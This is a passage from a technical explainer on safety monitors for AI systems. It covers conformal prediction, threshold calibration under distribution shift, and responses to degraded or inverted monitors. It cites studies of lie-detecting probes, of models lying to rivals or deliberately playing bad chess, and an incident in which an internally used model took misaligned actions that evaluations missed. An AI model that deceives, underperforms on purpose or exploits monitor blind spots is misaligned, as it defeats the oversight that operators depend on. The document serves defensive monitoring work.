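2. Give each case a nonconformity score, which is high when the classifier's output fits the true label badly. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gives to the true label.
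3. Sort these scores from lowest to highest and call the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, q. Here α is the error rate that the operator tolerates.
4. For a new case, compute the nonconformity score of each possible label. The prediction set contains every label that scores q or less.

With 99 calibration cases and α = 10 percent, q is the 90th lowest score. The guarantee assumes that the new case and the calibration cases are exchangeable, which means that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The new case's score for its true label is then equally likely to take any of the 100 positions among all the scores. It has a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90, and whenever it is, the set contains the true label. In general,

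1 − α ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1),

where the upper limit requires that no two scores tie.

This argument holds regardless of how good the classifier is. A classifier that outputs random numbers gets the same coverage as an excellent one, but with larger prediction sets.

### Coverage for the harmful class

When harm is rare, overall coverage is as poor a target as overall error. If 1 percent of cases are harmful, a monitor can reach 99 percent coverage by always answering "benign," which misses every harmful case.

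Split conformal prediction can meet its coverage target while missing most harmful transcripts, even when the data has not shifted. If the intact monitor in the running example outputs exact probabilities and the operator asks for 99 percent coverage, the method delivers 99 percent, but its prediction sets include "harmful" for only about 8 of the 100 harmful transcripts.

The remedy is to calibrate each class separately, using only that class's calibration cases. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) states the resulting guarantee, which is the one above applied within each class. For the harmful class, the operator sorts the monitor's scores for the n harmful calibration cases from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (n + 1) × α, rounded down. The prediction set then includes "harmful" for every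 new case that scores at least that high. The operator has to act on these cases, so they count as flagged here, and coverage for the harmful class equals recall.

With 19 harmful cases and α = 10 percent, the threshold is the second-lowest score. If there are fewer than nine harmful cases at the same α, no score qualifies as the threshold, so the method has to flag everything.

The 90 percent guarantee is an average over possible calibration samples. With 19 harmful cases, the true recall falls below 90 percent in 42 percent of samples and below 80 percent in 8 percent. An operator who wants 95 percent confidence that recall is at least 90 percent needs 29 harmful cases and must set the threshold at their lowest score. For the intact monitor, that threshold would typically flag about half of benign transcripts.

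The harmful calibration cases must also be representative of harmful traffic. Suppose the operator takes them from transcripts that the intact monitor flagged at the usual threshold of 1.645, because reviewers have read those. Their scores are all high, so the new threshold is about 1.81, and recall is 57 percent instead of 90.

### What 90 percent recall costs

Suppose the operator wants to flag 90 percent of harmful transcripts and has enough labels to place the threshold exactly. Before the shift, the threshold is 0.72. The table shows what happens under each failure if the operator keeps that threshold and if the operator recalibrates on labels from the new traffic.

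| Monitor | Harmful flagged, old threshold | Benign flagged, old threshold | Harmful flagged, new threshold | Benign flagged, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 90% | 24% | 90% | 24% |
| Degraded | 24% | 24% | 90% | 90% |
| Miscalibrated | 41% | 1% | 90% | 24% |
| Inverted | 4% | 24% | 90% | 99% |

All three failures break the guarantee if the old threshold is kept, and no calculation on the old calibration data can detect this. The shift has made the new cases non-exchangeable with the calibration cases, but the threshold computed from the calibration cases is the same as before. Miscalibration doesn't always reduce recall. If every score had risen by 1.5 instead of falling, the old threshold would catch 99.7 percent of harmful transcripts and flag 78 percent of benign ones.

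Fresh labels restore the guarantee for every monitor, including the inverted one, but the monitors then differ in how many benign transcripts they flag. Once its threshold moves, the miscalibrated monitor flags no more of them than the intact one. The degraded monitor has to flag 90 percent of benign transcripts, the same share as flagging at random would. The inverted monitor has to flag an even larger share, because its threshold must fall far enough to include the harmful transcripts that it scores lowest.

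A valid guarantee is therefore no evidence that a monitor is useful. An operator who checks only the coverage can even miss an inversion. Suppose the operator uses new labels to set 90 percent coverage for each class separately. The inverted monitor then returns both labels for 89 percent of transcripts, compared with 14 percent for the intact monitor. A set containing both labels always counts as correct. When the inverted monitor returns a single label for a harmful transcript, that label is "benign" nine times out of ten.

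The share of benign transcripts flagged is also a noisy measurement when there are few harmful labels. With 19 harmful labels, 95 percent of samples would put this share between 9 and 59 percent for the intact monitor, 74 and 99 percent for the degraded one, and 95 and 100 percent for the inverted one. The share can therefore show that a monitor no longer ranks harmful transcripts above benign ones, but the AUROC is better at separating a degraded monitor from an inverted one.

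An operator can instead guarantee a maximum false positive rate, which is much easier because it requires no harmful calibration cases. A poor ranking then leads to missed harm rather than false alarms.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, found this pattern in real monitors. Their monitor raises an alarm the first time a safety signal drops below a threshold. They set the threshold using labelled cases from the same distribution as the test data. On single-turn conversations, with a signal from a model trained for that task, the monitor caught nearly all unsafe outputs. On multi-turn conversations, with a signal from Llama Guard, it caught fewer than 80 percent. The false alarm rate stayed within its limit in both cases.

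They also compared two signals for detecting wrong solutions to maths problems. With false alarms limited to about 30 percent, monitors that used a separate checking model caught more than 90 percent of wrong solutions, while monitors that used only the solving model's own token probabilities caught about half.

### Reweighting old labels

Since new harmful labels are expensive, an operator might try to correct the old ones. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, do this for covariate shift. Each calibration case gets a weight

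w(x) = density of x in the new data / density of x in the old data,

so inputs that have become more common count for more. In step 3 of the algorithm, each case previously had a share of 1/(n + 1). Its share is now

w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)),

where x is the new case. The threshold q is the lowest nonconformity score at which the shares of all calibration cases up to that score add up to 1 − α. The new case's own share counts as an infinitely high score, since its label is unknown. If the weights are exact, coverage is again at least 1 − α.

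The density ratio is rarely known, but an operator can estimate it without new labels by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the classifier assigns probability p to an input being new, that input's weight is p / (1 − p), up to a constant that cancels out.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, with a target coverage of 90 percent. A simulated shift in the inputs cut the coverage of ordinary split conformal prediction from 90.2 to 82.2 percent. Exact weights raised it to 90.8 percent, and estimated weights to 91.0 percent. But these inputs had only five variables, whereas text embeddings have hundreds or thousands.

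Suppose a monitor's old traffic was 90 percent chats and 10 percent code, and 1 percent of each was harmful. Harmful chats score 2 on average, and harmful code scores 0. A threshold of 0.29 then catches 90 percent of harmful cases. If code grows to half the traffic and nothing else changes, the same threshold catches only 67 percent. Weighted conformal prediction gives each old code example a weight of 5 and each chat a weight of 0.56, which lowers the threshold to −0.85 and restores recall to 90 percent. Because the weights are unequal, 100 old harmful examples are worth about 36 equally weighted ones.

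Like any reweighting, this method needs old data that contains enough cases like the new ones. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) explains that the method can fail badly when the density ratio has no upper limit or has to be learned, because a few calibration cases with huge weights can then determine the threshold. The paper proposes capping the weights and aiming for slightly higher coverage than required.

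Label shift is easier to handle. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, corrects it with the same kind of weighting. A monitor with a separate threshold for each class needs no correction, because label shift doesn't change how scores are distributed within each class.

### Why the weights miss a reversal

The weights depend only on the inputs, so they can't correct for a change in which inputs are harmful. If the labels reverse while the inputs stay the same, every weight is 1 and the threshold doesn't move. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes a related case, in which a language model changes its answers to the same questions after reading a transcript from its peers. Every weight was 1 because the questions hadn't changed, so the weighted and unweighted methods had identical coverage.

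Using the monitor's scores as the input barely helps. In the running example, the inversion changes the scores of only the harmful 1 percent of traffic, so most weights stay close to 1. With exact density ratios, the threshold for the harmful class drops from 0.72 to 0.62, and the monitor flags 5 percent of harmful transcripts instead of 4 percent, while the operator would believe it flags 90 percent.

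### When the weights collapse

Leong applied weighted conformal prediction, with a target coverage of 90 percent, to the four safety classifiers from the shift-detection experiment. To get the weights, Leong trained a logistic regression on the embeddings to separate 300 calibration prompts from the new ones, then limited the weights to between 0.1 and 10. The table gives the results for paraphrased prompts. Its last column is the number of equally weighted cases that would be as informative as the weighted ones.

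| Classifier | Coverage before shift | After shift, unweighted | After shift, weighted | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 39.5% | 78.5% | 46 |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 36.5% | 37% | 300 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 17.5% | 19% | 300 |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19% | 19.5% | 300 |

The effective sample size of 300 out of 300 means that the method had stopped working, although a value that high is normally a good sign. The embeddings have between 768 and 4,096 dimensions, which is enough for a logistic regression to separate a few hundred old prompts from the new ones perfectly. The regression then estimated that every old prompt had almost no chance of appearing in the new data, so all 300 weights ended up at the lower limit of 0.1, which is equivalent to no weighting. The same collapse occurred for these three classifiers on the other two shifts that Leong tested.

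Part of this separation is overfitting. Leong split one set of Text-Moderation embeddings at random into "old" and "new", so there was no shift to find. The logistic regression was still 94 percent accurate on its own training examples, but its AUROC on held-out examples was 0.53. About 30 percent of the weights fell to the lower limit. The same test on DeBERTa produced no collapse.

On a collection of public jailbreak prompts, reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation, prevented the collapse for both guard models. Coverage rose from 55.5 to 88.5 percent for Llama Guard and from 69 to 89.5 percent for ShieldGemma. ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again at 64 dimensions, and both models' weights collapsed at 128. Leong didn't measure how this repair affected coverage under the other shifts.

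The diagnosis of the collapse is more convincing than the figures for recovered coverage. All the calibration prompts were benign and all the new ones harmful, so the labels had changed as well as the inputs, and the theory behind the weights doesn't apply. The scores stayed fixed, so coverage could rise only if the threshold q rose, which makes the sets larger. A set containing both possible labels is always correct. Leong didn't measure the size of the sets, so the repaired guard models may have reached nearly 90 percent by returning both labels for most prompts.

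### Adjusting after every label

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about how the data changes, but they need the true label after each prediction. Their method replaces the fixed error rate α in the algorithm with a working value αₜ, which it updates after each case t:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the set missed the true label and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With a target of 10 percent and the paper's step size of 0.005, each miss lowers the working value by 0.0045, which makes later sets larger. Each success raises it by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel one miss. If the working value falls below zero, the set contains every label.

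Over T cases, the average error rate differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT),

whatever the data does. For the values above, this is 181/T, so the operator needs 18,100 labelled cases to be certain of being within one percentage point. In a test on stock-market volatility, a fixed method drifted far from its 90 percent target for some stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method stayed close to 90 percent for all 12 stocks examined. Volatility suits the method because the market reveals the right answer every day, whereas a safety monitor gets a label only when someone reviews the transcript.

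The method has the same weakness as ordinary conformal prediction when it is run on all traffic, because a monitor that always outputs "benign" already meets the target. The operator therefore has to run a separate update for harmful cases. At a prevalence of 1 percent, finding 18,100 harmful cases requires labelling about 1.8 million transcripts.

In practice, the method reacts much sooner than this worst-case bound suggests. If the running example's monitor inverts, the working value for the harmful class falls from 0.1 to about zero within roughly 25 harmful cases, or 2,500 transcripts. After that, the monitor flags every transcript most of the time. Recall returns to 90 percent on average, but the monitor no longer usefully separates harmful transcripts from harmless ones.

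The working value can't be used to tell which failure has occurred. If it still refers to the harmful scores from before the shift, 90 percent recall requires a value of 0.0027 for the miscalibrated monitor, 0.0005 for the degraded one and 0.00001 for the inverted one. A single miss moves the value by more than any of these amounts, so the method would make even the miscalibrated monitor flag everything after many of its misses, although that monitor only needs a new threshold. Gibbs and Candès recommend regularly refitting the score distribution on recent cases, which would avoid this.

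A smaller step would reduce the swings, but the sets would then adapt slowly (*Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift*, 2025). The follow-up method in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) adapts to shifts whose size is unknown and changes over time, but it still learns from the true labels.

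### Labels for one prompt in twenty

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs far fewer labels. For each case, the method either outputs a prediction set or requests the true label, never both. This suits a monitor that passes some cases to a person for labelling and gets no feedback on the rest.

The method chooses among a list of candidate thresholds. A threshold m puts in the set every label whose probability is within m of the most probable label's. A threshold earns nothing for a case if its set misses the true label. Otherwise it earns

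1 − m × (1 − β),

so smaller sets earn more, and β controls how strongly the method favours coverage over small sets. The method asks for labels at random. Each label shows what every threshold would have earned on that case, and the method scales the result up to account for the cases without labels. It then picks thresholds at random, strongly favouring those with high estimated earnings.

Skalse and colleagues tested this on WildGuardMix, a public collection of prompts with safety labels. They trained a small language model, DistilBERT, to sort plain prompts into one safe class and 13 kinds of risk. Its accuracy was 78.5 percent on plain prompts and 59.1 percent on prompts rewritten to disguise the request. The method queried labels for about 5 percent of prompts.

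With β = 0.75 and 64 candidate thresholds, coverage on the rewritten prompts was 72.1 percent, and the sets contained 2.99 of the 14 labels on average. Coverage counts every request for a label as a miss, so the sets that the method did output contained the correct label about 76 percent of the time. With eight candidate thresholds, coverage was 77.6 percent, but the sets contained 5.75 labels on average. The method of Gibbs and Candès, which received the label of every prompt, produced smaller sets at similar coverage. Skalse and colleagues found the gap surprisingly small given that advantage.

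The formal guarantee is much weaker than the measured result. With 6,404 prompts and 64 thresholds, the guaranteed lower bound on average coverage is only about 48 percent at β = 0.75. Bringing that bound within 5 points of β would take about a million prompts. The guarantee also applies to all classes together, so a rare kind of risk could be missing from every set without violating it.

Skalse and colleagues point out that no method of this kind can guarantee small sets. If the classifier always gives the true label the lowest probability, the sets must contain every label, which is the multi-class version of an inverted monitor's 99 percent.

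### Why useful sets need new labels

All of these methods need either new labels or an assumption about the shift. Han and colleagues prove that any method needs one or the other to achieve coverage in every class with prediction sets no larger than necessary. Unlabelled data can't reveal the direction of a monitor's ranking, and their theorem shows how the same lack of information leads to larger prediction sets.

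Suppose a new product accounts for 30 percent of traffic, and the monitor gives all of the product's transcripts low scores. In one world, none of them are harmful. In another, they contain a fifth of all harmful transcripts, spread evenly among the harmless ones. The inputs and scores are the same in both worlds, so a method without new labels has to treat the product the same way in both. To guarantee 90 percent coverage for the harmful class, it has to include "harmful" in the prediction set for at least half of the product's transcripts. In the first world, this adds false alarms on at least 15 percent of all traffic. Randomising the decisions or collecting more unlabelled data doesn't prevent this.

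Han and colleagues also measured how well old labels work on real shifts in images and recordings of human movement. They compared a single threshold for all classes with a separate threshold for each class, setting both on old data with a 90 percent target. The arrows in the table point from the single threshold to the separate ones.

| Shift | Overall coverage | Coverage in worst class | Average labels per set |
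|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art to photographs, 65 classes | 98% → 97% | 19% → 86% | 1.56 → 3.31 |
| Sketches to photographs, 345 classes | 97% → 95% | 46% → 62% | 4.88 → 13.93 |
| Movements by new people, 60 classes | 88% → 88% | 70% → 77% | 3.85 → 4.74 |
| Movements from another dataset, 5 classes | 50% → 49% | 0% → 0.1% | 0.72 → 0.75 |

In the first row, overall coverage was well above the target, but the method missed four in five examples of one class. Separate thresholds fixed most of this problem. In the second row, they improved coverage of the worst class but lowered average coverage over the weakest tenth of classes from 87 to 78 percent. In the last row, they made almost no difference. Han and colleagues found nothing in the old thresholds that would have predicted these outcomes.

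With labels from the new data, the procedure guarantees coverage in every class at once. For each class, it picks the tightest threshold that the sample can support at the chosen confidence. If the sample is too small, it includes that class's label in every prediction set. To guarantee 90 percent coverage in both classes of a two-class monitor, with 95 percent confidence that both guarantees hold, it needs at least 42 labelled cases from each class to set usable thresholds. If 1 percent of transcripts are harmful, the operator would find 42 harmful cases in about 4,200 random transcripts. Placing a threshold twice as precisely takes about four times as many labels.

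Larger samples also reduce how much the prediction sets must grow to give that confidence. In the test with new people, the sets were 4.4 times as large as ordinary conformal sets built from the same labels when each class had 79 labels, and 2.25 times as large when each had 149.

The rarest classes largely determine how many labels are needed. In a simulation with 345 classes, Han and colleagues drew enough random labels to give each class the 91 it needed if all classes were equally common. When the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest, 59 percent of the classes had no usable threshold. The imbalance may be larger in a safety monitor's traffic, with 99 benign cases for every harmful one.

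## Choosing a safeguard for each diagnosis

A diagnosis affects what the operator does with the monitor, current traffic, and past decisions the monitor influenced. The table gives a response to each result of the diagnostic tests. If a monitor works on chats but not on code, the operator should treat the two separately.

| Diagnosis | Monitor | Current traffic | Past decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
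| Miscalibrated | Reset the threshold or refit the probabilities on new labels, then check the result on other labels | Keep using the monitor | Apply the new threshold to stored scores |
| Degraded | Retrain or replace it | Rely on other safeguards and stop counting the monitor as one | Rescore stored cases with the replacement; review penalties that rest on the old flags |
| Inverted | Stop acting on its score | Send cases to another judge, including those with low scores | Re-examine the cases it passed, lowest scores first |
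| Unknown | Keep recording scores and label more cases | Restrict the service, use a slower judge or review at random | Keep the records until there is a diagnosis |

A partly degraded monitor can stay in use if the operator resets its threshold and plans around its lower recall.

### Resetting a threshold

When an update to the underlying language model has shifted a probe's scores, the operator can reset the threshold without collecting new labels. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored benign prompts through the updated model and set the threshold so that 1 percent of them scored above it. In all nine comparisons where they tried this, the average false positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

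Resetting the threshold doesn't necessarily restore recall. False alarms rose most in a comparison involving an update of Mistral-7B. Recall rose from 39.6 to 79.1 percent after the update because the old threshold flagged far more prompts of every kind, then fell to 35.1 percent after the reset. For the same update on a second dataset, recall after the reset was also lower than before the update. In the other seven comparisons, it stayed close to its old value or rose.

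Stored prompts are suitable when the model has changed and the users haven't. If the users have changed, the operator needs benign examples from the new traffic. Unlabelled traffic is a risky substitute. Shire and Kim tried keeping the threshold at the same rank among unlabelled prompts before and after an update. This worked when 1 percent of the prompts were harmful both times. When the harmful share rose to 5 percent, the additional high scores pushed the threshold up, and recall fell to between 20 and 32 percent.

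A single reset can also miss the target false positive rate by chance. With 1,000 benign prompts and a 1 percent target, the new threshold is the tenth-highest score, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.7 percent. The operator should check the threshold on prompts that weren't used to set it, and repeat the check after every model update, as Shire and Kim recommend. They also tested a quick check that uses only the mean and spread of the stored prompts' scores. Across 156 combinations of update and layer, it caught 92 percent of the cases where the false positive rate had at least doubled or halved, while a check on AUROC caught 2 percent.

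Past decisions are easy to correct if the operator has kept the scores. In the running example where every score fell by 1.5, the corrected threshold picks out 538 transcripts that the monitor should have flagged but didn't, and about 51 of them are harmful. If the scores had risen instead, the same calculation would find the requests that the monitor blocked only because of the shift.

### Replacing a degraded monitor

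Retraining works best with labelled examples from the new traffic. Yoo and Skapars tested probes on two sets of insider-trading examples. Probes trained on roleplaying had AUROCs of 0.874 and 0.706, while probes trained on other examples from the same set had 0.936 and 0.950.

More examples of familiar kinds help much less. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Anthropic Alignment Science blog, 2026), Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues collected about 200,000 labelled examples of language models lying or telling the truth in 12 settings. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether a transcript contained a lie, training on half of the types of lie and testing on the other half. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types in the training data but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new types, barely better than prompting the same model without fine-tuning. Combining more datasets didn't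 help, and most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples.

The detectors seem to have learned what each setting looks like. Training on cases where a model denied being able to draw with text characters helped them detect models that deliberately played bad chess, which also involves a claimed inability, but training on factual lies didn't help with roleplay. The labels are uncertain, since an automated judge changed about a quarter of them during cleaning, and some of the supposed lies may have been confusion. But label noise probably isn't the main reason for the gap, because the detectors did very well on the types they had trained on.

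A larger model with a simple prompt was often the better replacement. Qwen3-235B reached AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99 without fine-tuning. Such a model takes far more compute than a probe to run on every transcript, so an operator may have to limit it to the traffic on which the old monitor has failed. Either replacement's score on familiar data is weak evidence of how it will do on new kinds of traffic. A better test is to leave some kinds of harm out of the training data and measure recall on those, as Feng and colleagues did with their guard models.

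Retraining can even turn a sound probe into an inverted one. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) set up a game in which a language model has a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained probes on conversations with allies to read the true bit. In those conversations the true bit always matches the answer the model is expected to give, so a probe can learn either one. With rivals the two are opposites, so a probe that has learned the expected answer ranks the true bit backwards.

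Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 different system prompts and trained a new probe for each. On conversations with rivals, the AUROCs of these probes ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, trained under another prompt and never updated, stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. The probe that scored 0.080 was right on every held-out conversation with an ally, so it would have passed a test on that kind of data alone. The experiment used a very simple game with one-character answers, and the probes detect truth rather than harm. Even so, the labelled sample used to test a retrained monitor should include every kind of traffic the monitor will score.

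Until the replacement is ready, the operator should plan as if the degraded monitor didn't exist. Its past scores can't be used to find the harmful transcripts it missed. In the running example, about 95 of these are scattered at random among the 9,500 transcripts it didn't flag, so the replacement has to rescore all 9,500. About 495 of the monitor's 500 flags were false alarms, so the operator should review any account suspensions that relied on its flags alone.

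### Reopening the cases an inverted monitor passed

An operator can still use an inverted monitor's past scores to find harmful transcripts, by starting with the lowest. In the running example, the 500 lowest-scoring transcripts contain about 25 of the 100 harmful ones, compared with 5 in a random 500. Harmful transcripts become sparser after that, with 38 in the lowest 1,000 and 84 in the lowest 5,000. People can read the first few hundred, and a second model can screen the rest.

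The operator also has to decide how far back to re-examine cases. The natural starting point is the last date on which a labelled sample showed that the monitor still ranked cases correctly. An operator who hasn't labelled a random sample since deployment may have to re-examine every case since then.

### Flipping the sign

The easiest repair for an inverted monitor is to multiply every score by −1. This reverses every comparison, so an AUROC of 0.24 becomes 0.76. It requires no training and takes minutes. In the running example, the flipped monitor catches 26 percent of harmful transcripts at a 5 percent false positive rate, compared with less than 1 percent for the inverted monitor and 64 percent for the intact one.

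The trouble is that the right sign depends on the data. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, studied a score that needs only safe examples. It averages the embeddings of known safe responses and measures how similar a new response is to that average. Call the average safe embedding s and the average unsafe one u. Safe responses score higher on average only if

u · s < s · s.

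The safe examples determine the right-hand side, but the left-hand side depends on unsafe responses that the developer hasn't seen. Kadadekar proves that the same safe examples are compatible with either direction.

Flipping a score can help on one dataset and not on another. Kadadekar tested four embedding models on three datasets, using AUROC to measure how often the score ranked a safe response above an unsafe one. On Aegis, which a jury of language models had labelled, the AUROCs were 0.358 to 0.405, so flipping the score would have raised them to between 0.595 and 0.642. On BeaverTails, which people had labelled, they were 0.509 to 0.545, and flipping would have pushed all four below 0.5. The BeaverTails values are close to chance and only one is clearly above it, so the evidence that the direction changed between datasets is weaker than the evidence that it was reversed on Aegis. Still,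 an operator who had chosen the sign on Aegis would have gained nothing by using it on BeaverTails.

Deciding whether to flip a monitor's scores requires labels, which can often be used to build a better monitor instead. Kadadekar also scored responses along the direction from the average unsafe embedding to the average safe one. On Aegis, this reached an AUROC of 0.754 to 0.793, well above what flipping could achieve. With only 80 labelled unsafe responses, it reached 0.720 to 0.791. Replacing the unsafe examples with an unlabelled sample worked poorly when few responses in the sample were unsafe. When 5 percent were unsafe, AUROC stayed within 0.063 of chance on all three datasets.

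A flip also reverses any part of the monitor that still worked. In the two-feature monitor with the reversed shortcut, flipping raises the AUROC from 0.32 to 0.68, while retraining raises it to 0.79, because the flip reverses the core feature too. The damage is worse when the inversion affects only part of the traffic. Flipping Jayabahu's worst probe would raise its AUROC on rivals from 0.080 to 0.920, but the probe would then be wrong on every conversation with an ally. In another model, which had learned through training to lie to rivals, a probe trained on allies alone had an AUROC of 0.006 on rivals, and one trained on both had 1.000. The second probe also had about twice as many examples, so the mixture may not explain all of the improvement, but a single probe could evidently work on rivals without a flip.

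There is a period in which flipping makes sense, because an operator needs fewer labels to recognise a strong inversion than to train a replacement. If 1 percent of traffic is harmful, 20 harmful examples take about 2,000 random labels, and 80 take about 8,000. In between, the operator can use the flipped score as a stopgap under these conditions:

- Labels from the affected traffic put the whole confidence interval for AUROC below 0.5, and a second labelled sample confirms it.
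- The operator can identify the affected traffic and flips the score only there.
- The flipped score decides which cases people or a second model look at first. It never clears a case or blocks a user by itself.
- Random review continues, and the flip has an end date.

Under these conditions, a wrong sign mainly wastes reviewers' time. If the traffic changed back and the monitor recovered, the 500 transcripts that the flipped score ranked highest would include almost no harmful ones, and reviewers could notice the error only through random review.

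### Why some review should always be random

Suppose reviewers can read 500 of the 10,000 transcripts in each batch. The table shows how many of the 100 harmful ones they would find under three ways of choosing which 500 to read.

| Monitor | 500 highest scores | 500 at random | 400 highest, 100 random from the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 62 | 5 | 58 |
| Miscalibrated (all scores fall by 1.5) | 62 | 5 | 58 |
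| Degraded | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Inverted | 0.4 | 5 | 1.3 |

Reviewing the 500 transcripts with the highest scores already protects against miscalibration, because the same transcripts still rank highest. Selecting high scores by any rule fails under inversion, because an inverted monitor tends to score unsafe transcripts lower than safe ones.

While the monitor is healthy, moving 100 reviews to a random sample means reviewers find about four fewer harmful transcripts per batch, a drop of 6 percent. The loss is small because the transcripts that drop out, ranked 401 to 500, are the least suspicious of the original 500 and contain only four or five harmful ones. Moving 50 reviews loses about two. If the operator adds 100 random reviews instead of moving existing ones, reviewers lose no detections but have 20 percent more to read. Random review also reduces users' privacy, because people read conversations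 that nothing had singled out, though 343 of the 400 highest-scoring transcripts are harmless too.

If reviewers suddenly stop finding harm among the 400 highest scores, the harmful users may have left or the monitor may have inverted. The 100 random transcripts help distinguish the two. If the monitor has inverted, they contain about one harmful case per batch, so reviewers have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one within three batches. The operator can then review the 500 lowest-scoring transcripts instead of a regular batch. About 25 of these would be harmful if the monitor had inverted, and almost none if it were intact.

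### Acting before there is a diagnosis

An operator who suspects a shift may have too few labels to tell which failure has occurred. At 500 random labels per batch, finding 20 harmful transcripts takes about four batches. In the meantime, the operator can refuse the affected traffic, send all of it to a slower judge, or let it through and rely on random review. Suppose the slower judge catches 90 percent of harmful transcripts and wrongly flags 5 percent of benign ones.

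| Response | Harmful cases stopped | Benign cases refused | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse all affected traffic | 100 | 9,900 | Users lose the service |
| Slower judge on every case | 90 | 495 | Delay and computing cost |
| Random review of 500 cases | 5, found afterwards | 0 | 95 harmful cases go unread |

Replacing the judge with a complete refusal stops 10 more harmful cases and turns away 9,405 more benign ones. That is worth doing only if one missed case does more damage than about 940 wrongful refusals, which could be true of help with a biological weapon but not of a rude message. Restricting only one new product or language keeps the same ratio but turns away far fewer users, so the operator should first find the smallest part of the traffic that could be affected.

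The judge is usually the sensible compromise if the operator can afford it, though using one for every case cost about fifty times as much as the Gemini cascade. In its August 2026 statement on pacing model development, OpenAI estimated that its multistage monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it covered. A slower judge can also fail silently. The reasoning models Leong tested did so when they ran out of tokens, so the operator should count missing answers from the first day.

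Random review alone is suitable when the operator can undo the harm after discovering it, for example by closing a spam account. Random review would find about 20 of 400 harmful transcripts over the four batches needed to reach a diagnosis.

Restrictions can also delay the work of a laboratory's own staff. After a July 2026 security incident involving its models, OpenAI paused its use of frontier models in research clusters for work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed each workload separately. In August, it reported that a significant number of workloads were still on hold.

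### Why miss rates don't simply multiply

Developers seldom rely on a monitor alone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists model alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block requests, and monitoring as parts of what it calls defence in depth. Multiplying the layers' miss rates to estimate the strength of such a system assumes that the layers miss cases independently. Under that assumption, a monitor that misses 36 percent of harmful cases and a second judge that misses 10 percent would together miss 3.6 percent.

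Multiplying the miss rates is correct only if both layers check every case and their errors are independent. If the judge receives only the cases the monitor flags, the recalls multiply instead.

| Monitor | Missed by the monitor | Missed if both examine every case | Missed if the judge sees only flagged cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 36% | 3.6% | 43% |
| Degraded | 95% | 9.5% | 96% |
| Inverted | 99.6% | 10% | 99.6% |

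If both layers examine every case, an inverted monitor adds almost nothing, but the judge still catches 90 percent of harmful cases. If the judge depends on the monitor's flags, the inversion disables both layers. An operator still using the old miss rate of 36 percent would then believe that 3.6 percent of harmful cases get through, when nearly all of them do.

Errors that aren't independent cause a further problem. In general,

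share missed by both = share the monitor misses × share of those that the second layer also misses.

An inverted monitor can raise the last term by letting through the cases that the next layer handles worst. This happened in Luo and colleagues' experiment, where the filter mostly blocked requests that the model would have refused anyway. Of the 100 altered harmful requests, 27 got past the model and 65 got past the filter. If the two had failed independently, about 18 would have got past both, but 23 did.

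A failed monitor can also make the other layers look better than they are. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes classifiers, automated detection and human review among the tools the company uses after a launch to find out whether it needs more safeguards. If the classifier is inverted, it will flag very little harm, and the operator may conclude that the model's training is working. Human review can correct that impression only if reviewers also check material the classifier didn't flag.

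### Testing a monitor before relying on it again

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use of a model that could work by itself for long periods, staff saw unwanted behaviour that the existing evaluations hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of the model's actions instead of each action separately. To test the new safeguards, it replayed a small set of past tasks in which the model had misbehaved.

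The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. The company restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. It had made the first version deliberately cautious and has since adjusted it to interrupt users less often.

Replaying known incidents is a good test of whether a new monitor would have caught them. It is weaker evidence about recall in general, because there were few incidents, they included only misbehaviour that someone had already noticed, and the model didn't always repeat the same actions. It also can't measure the false positive rate, because that requires ordinary sessions. A fuller test would add a labelled random sample of recent traffic.

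The *Frontier Governance Framework* also states that OpenAI records why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions could invalidate that justification. Before deploying a monitor, an operator could likewise write down which AUROC, false positive rate or new kind of traffic would trigger a new test. Outside evaluators can carry out some of these tests. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems.
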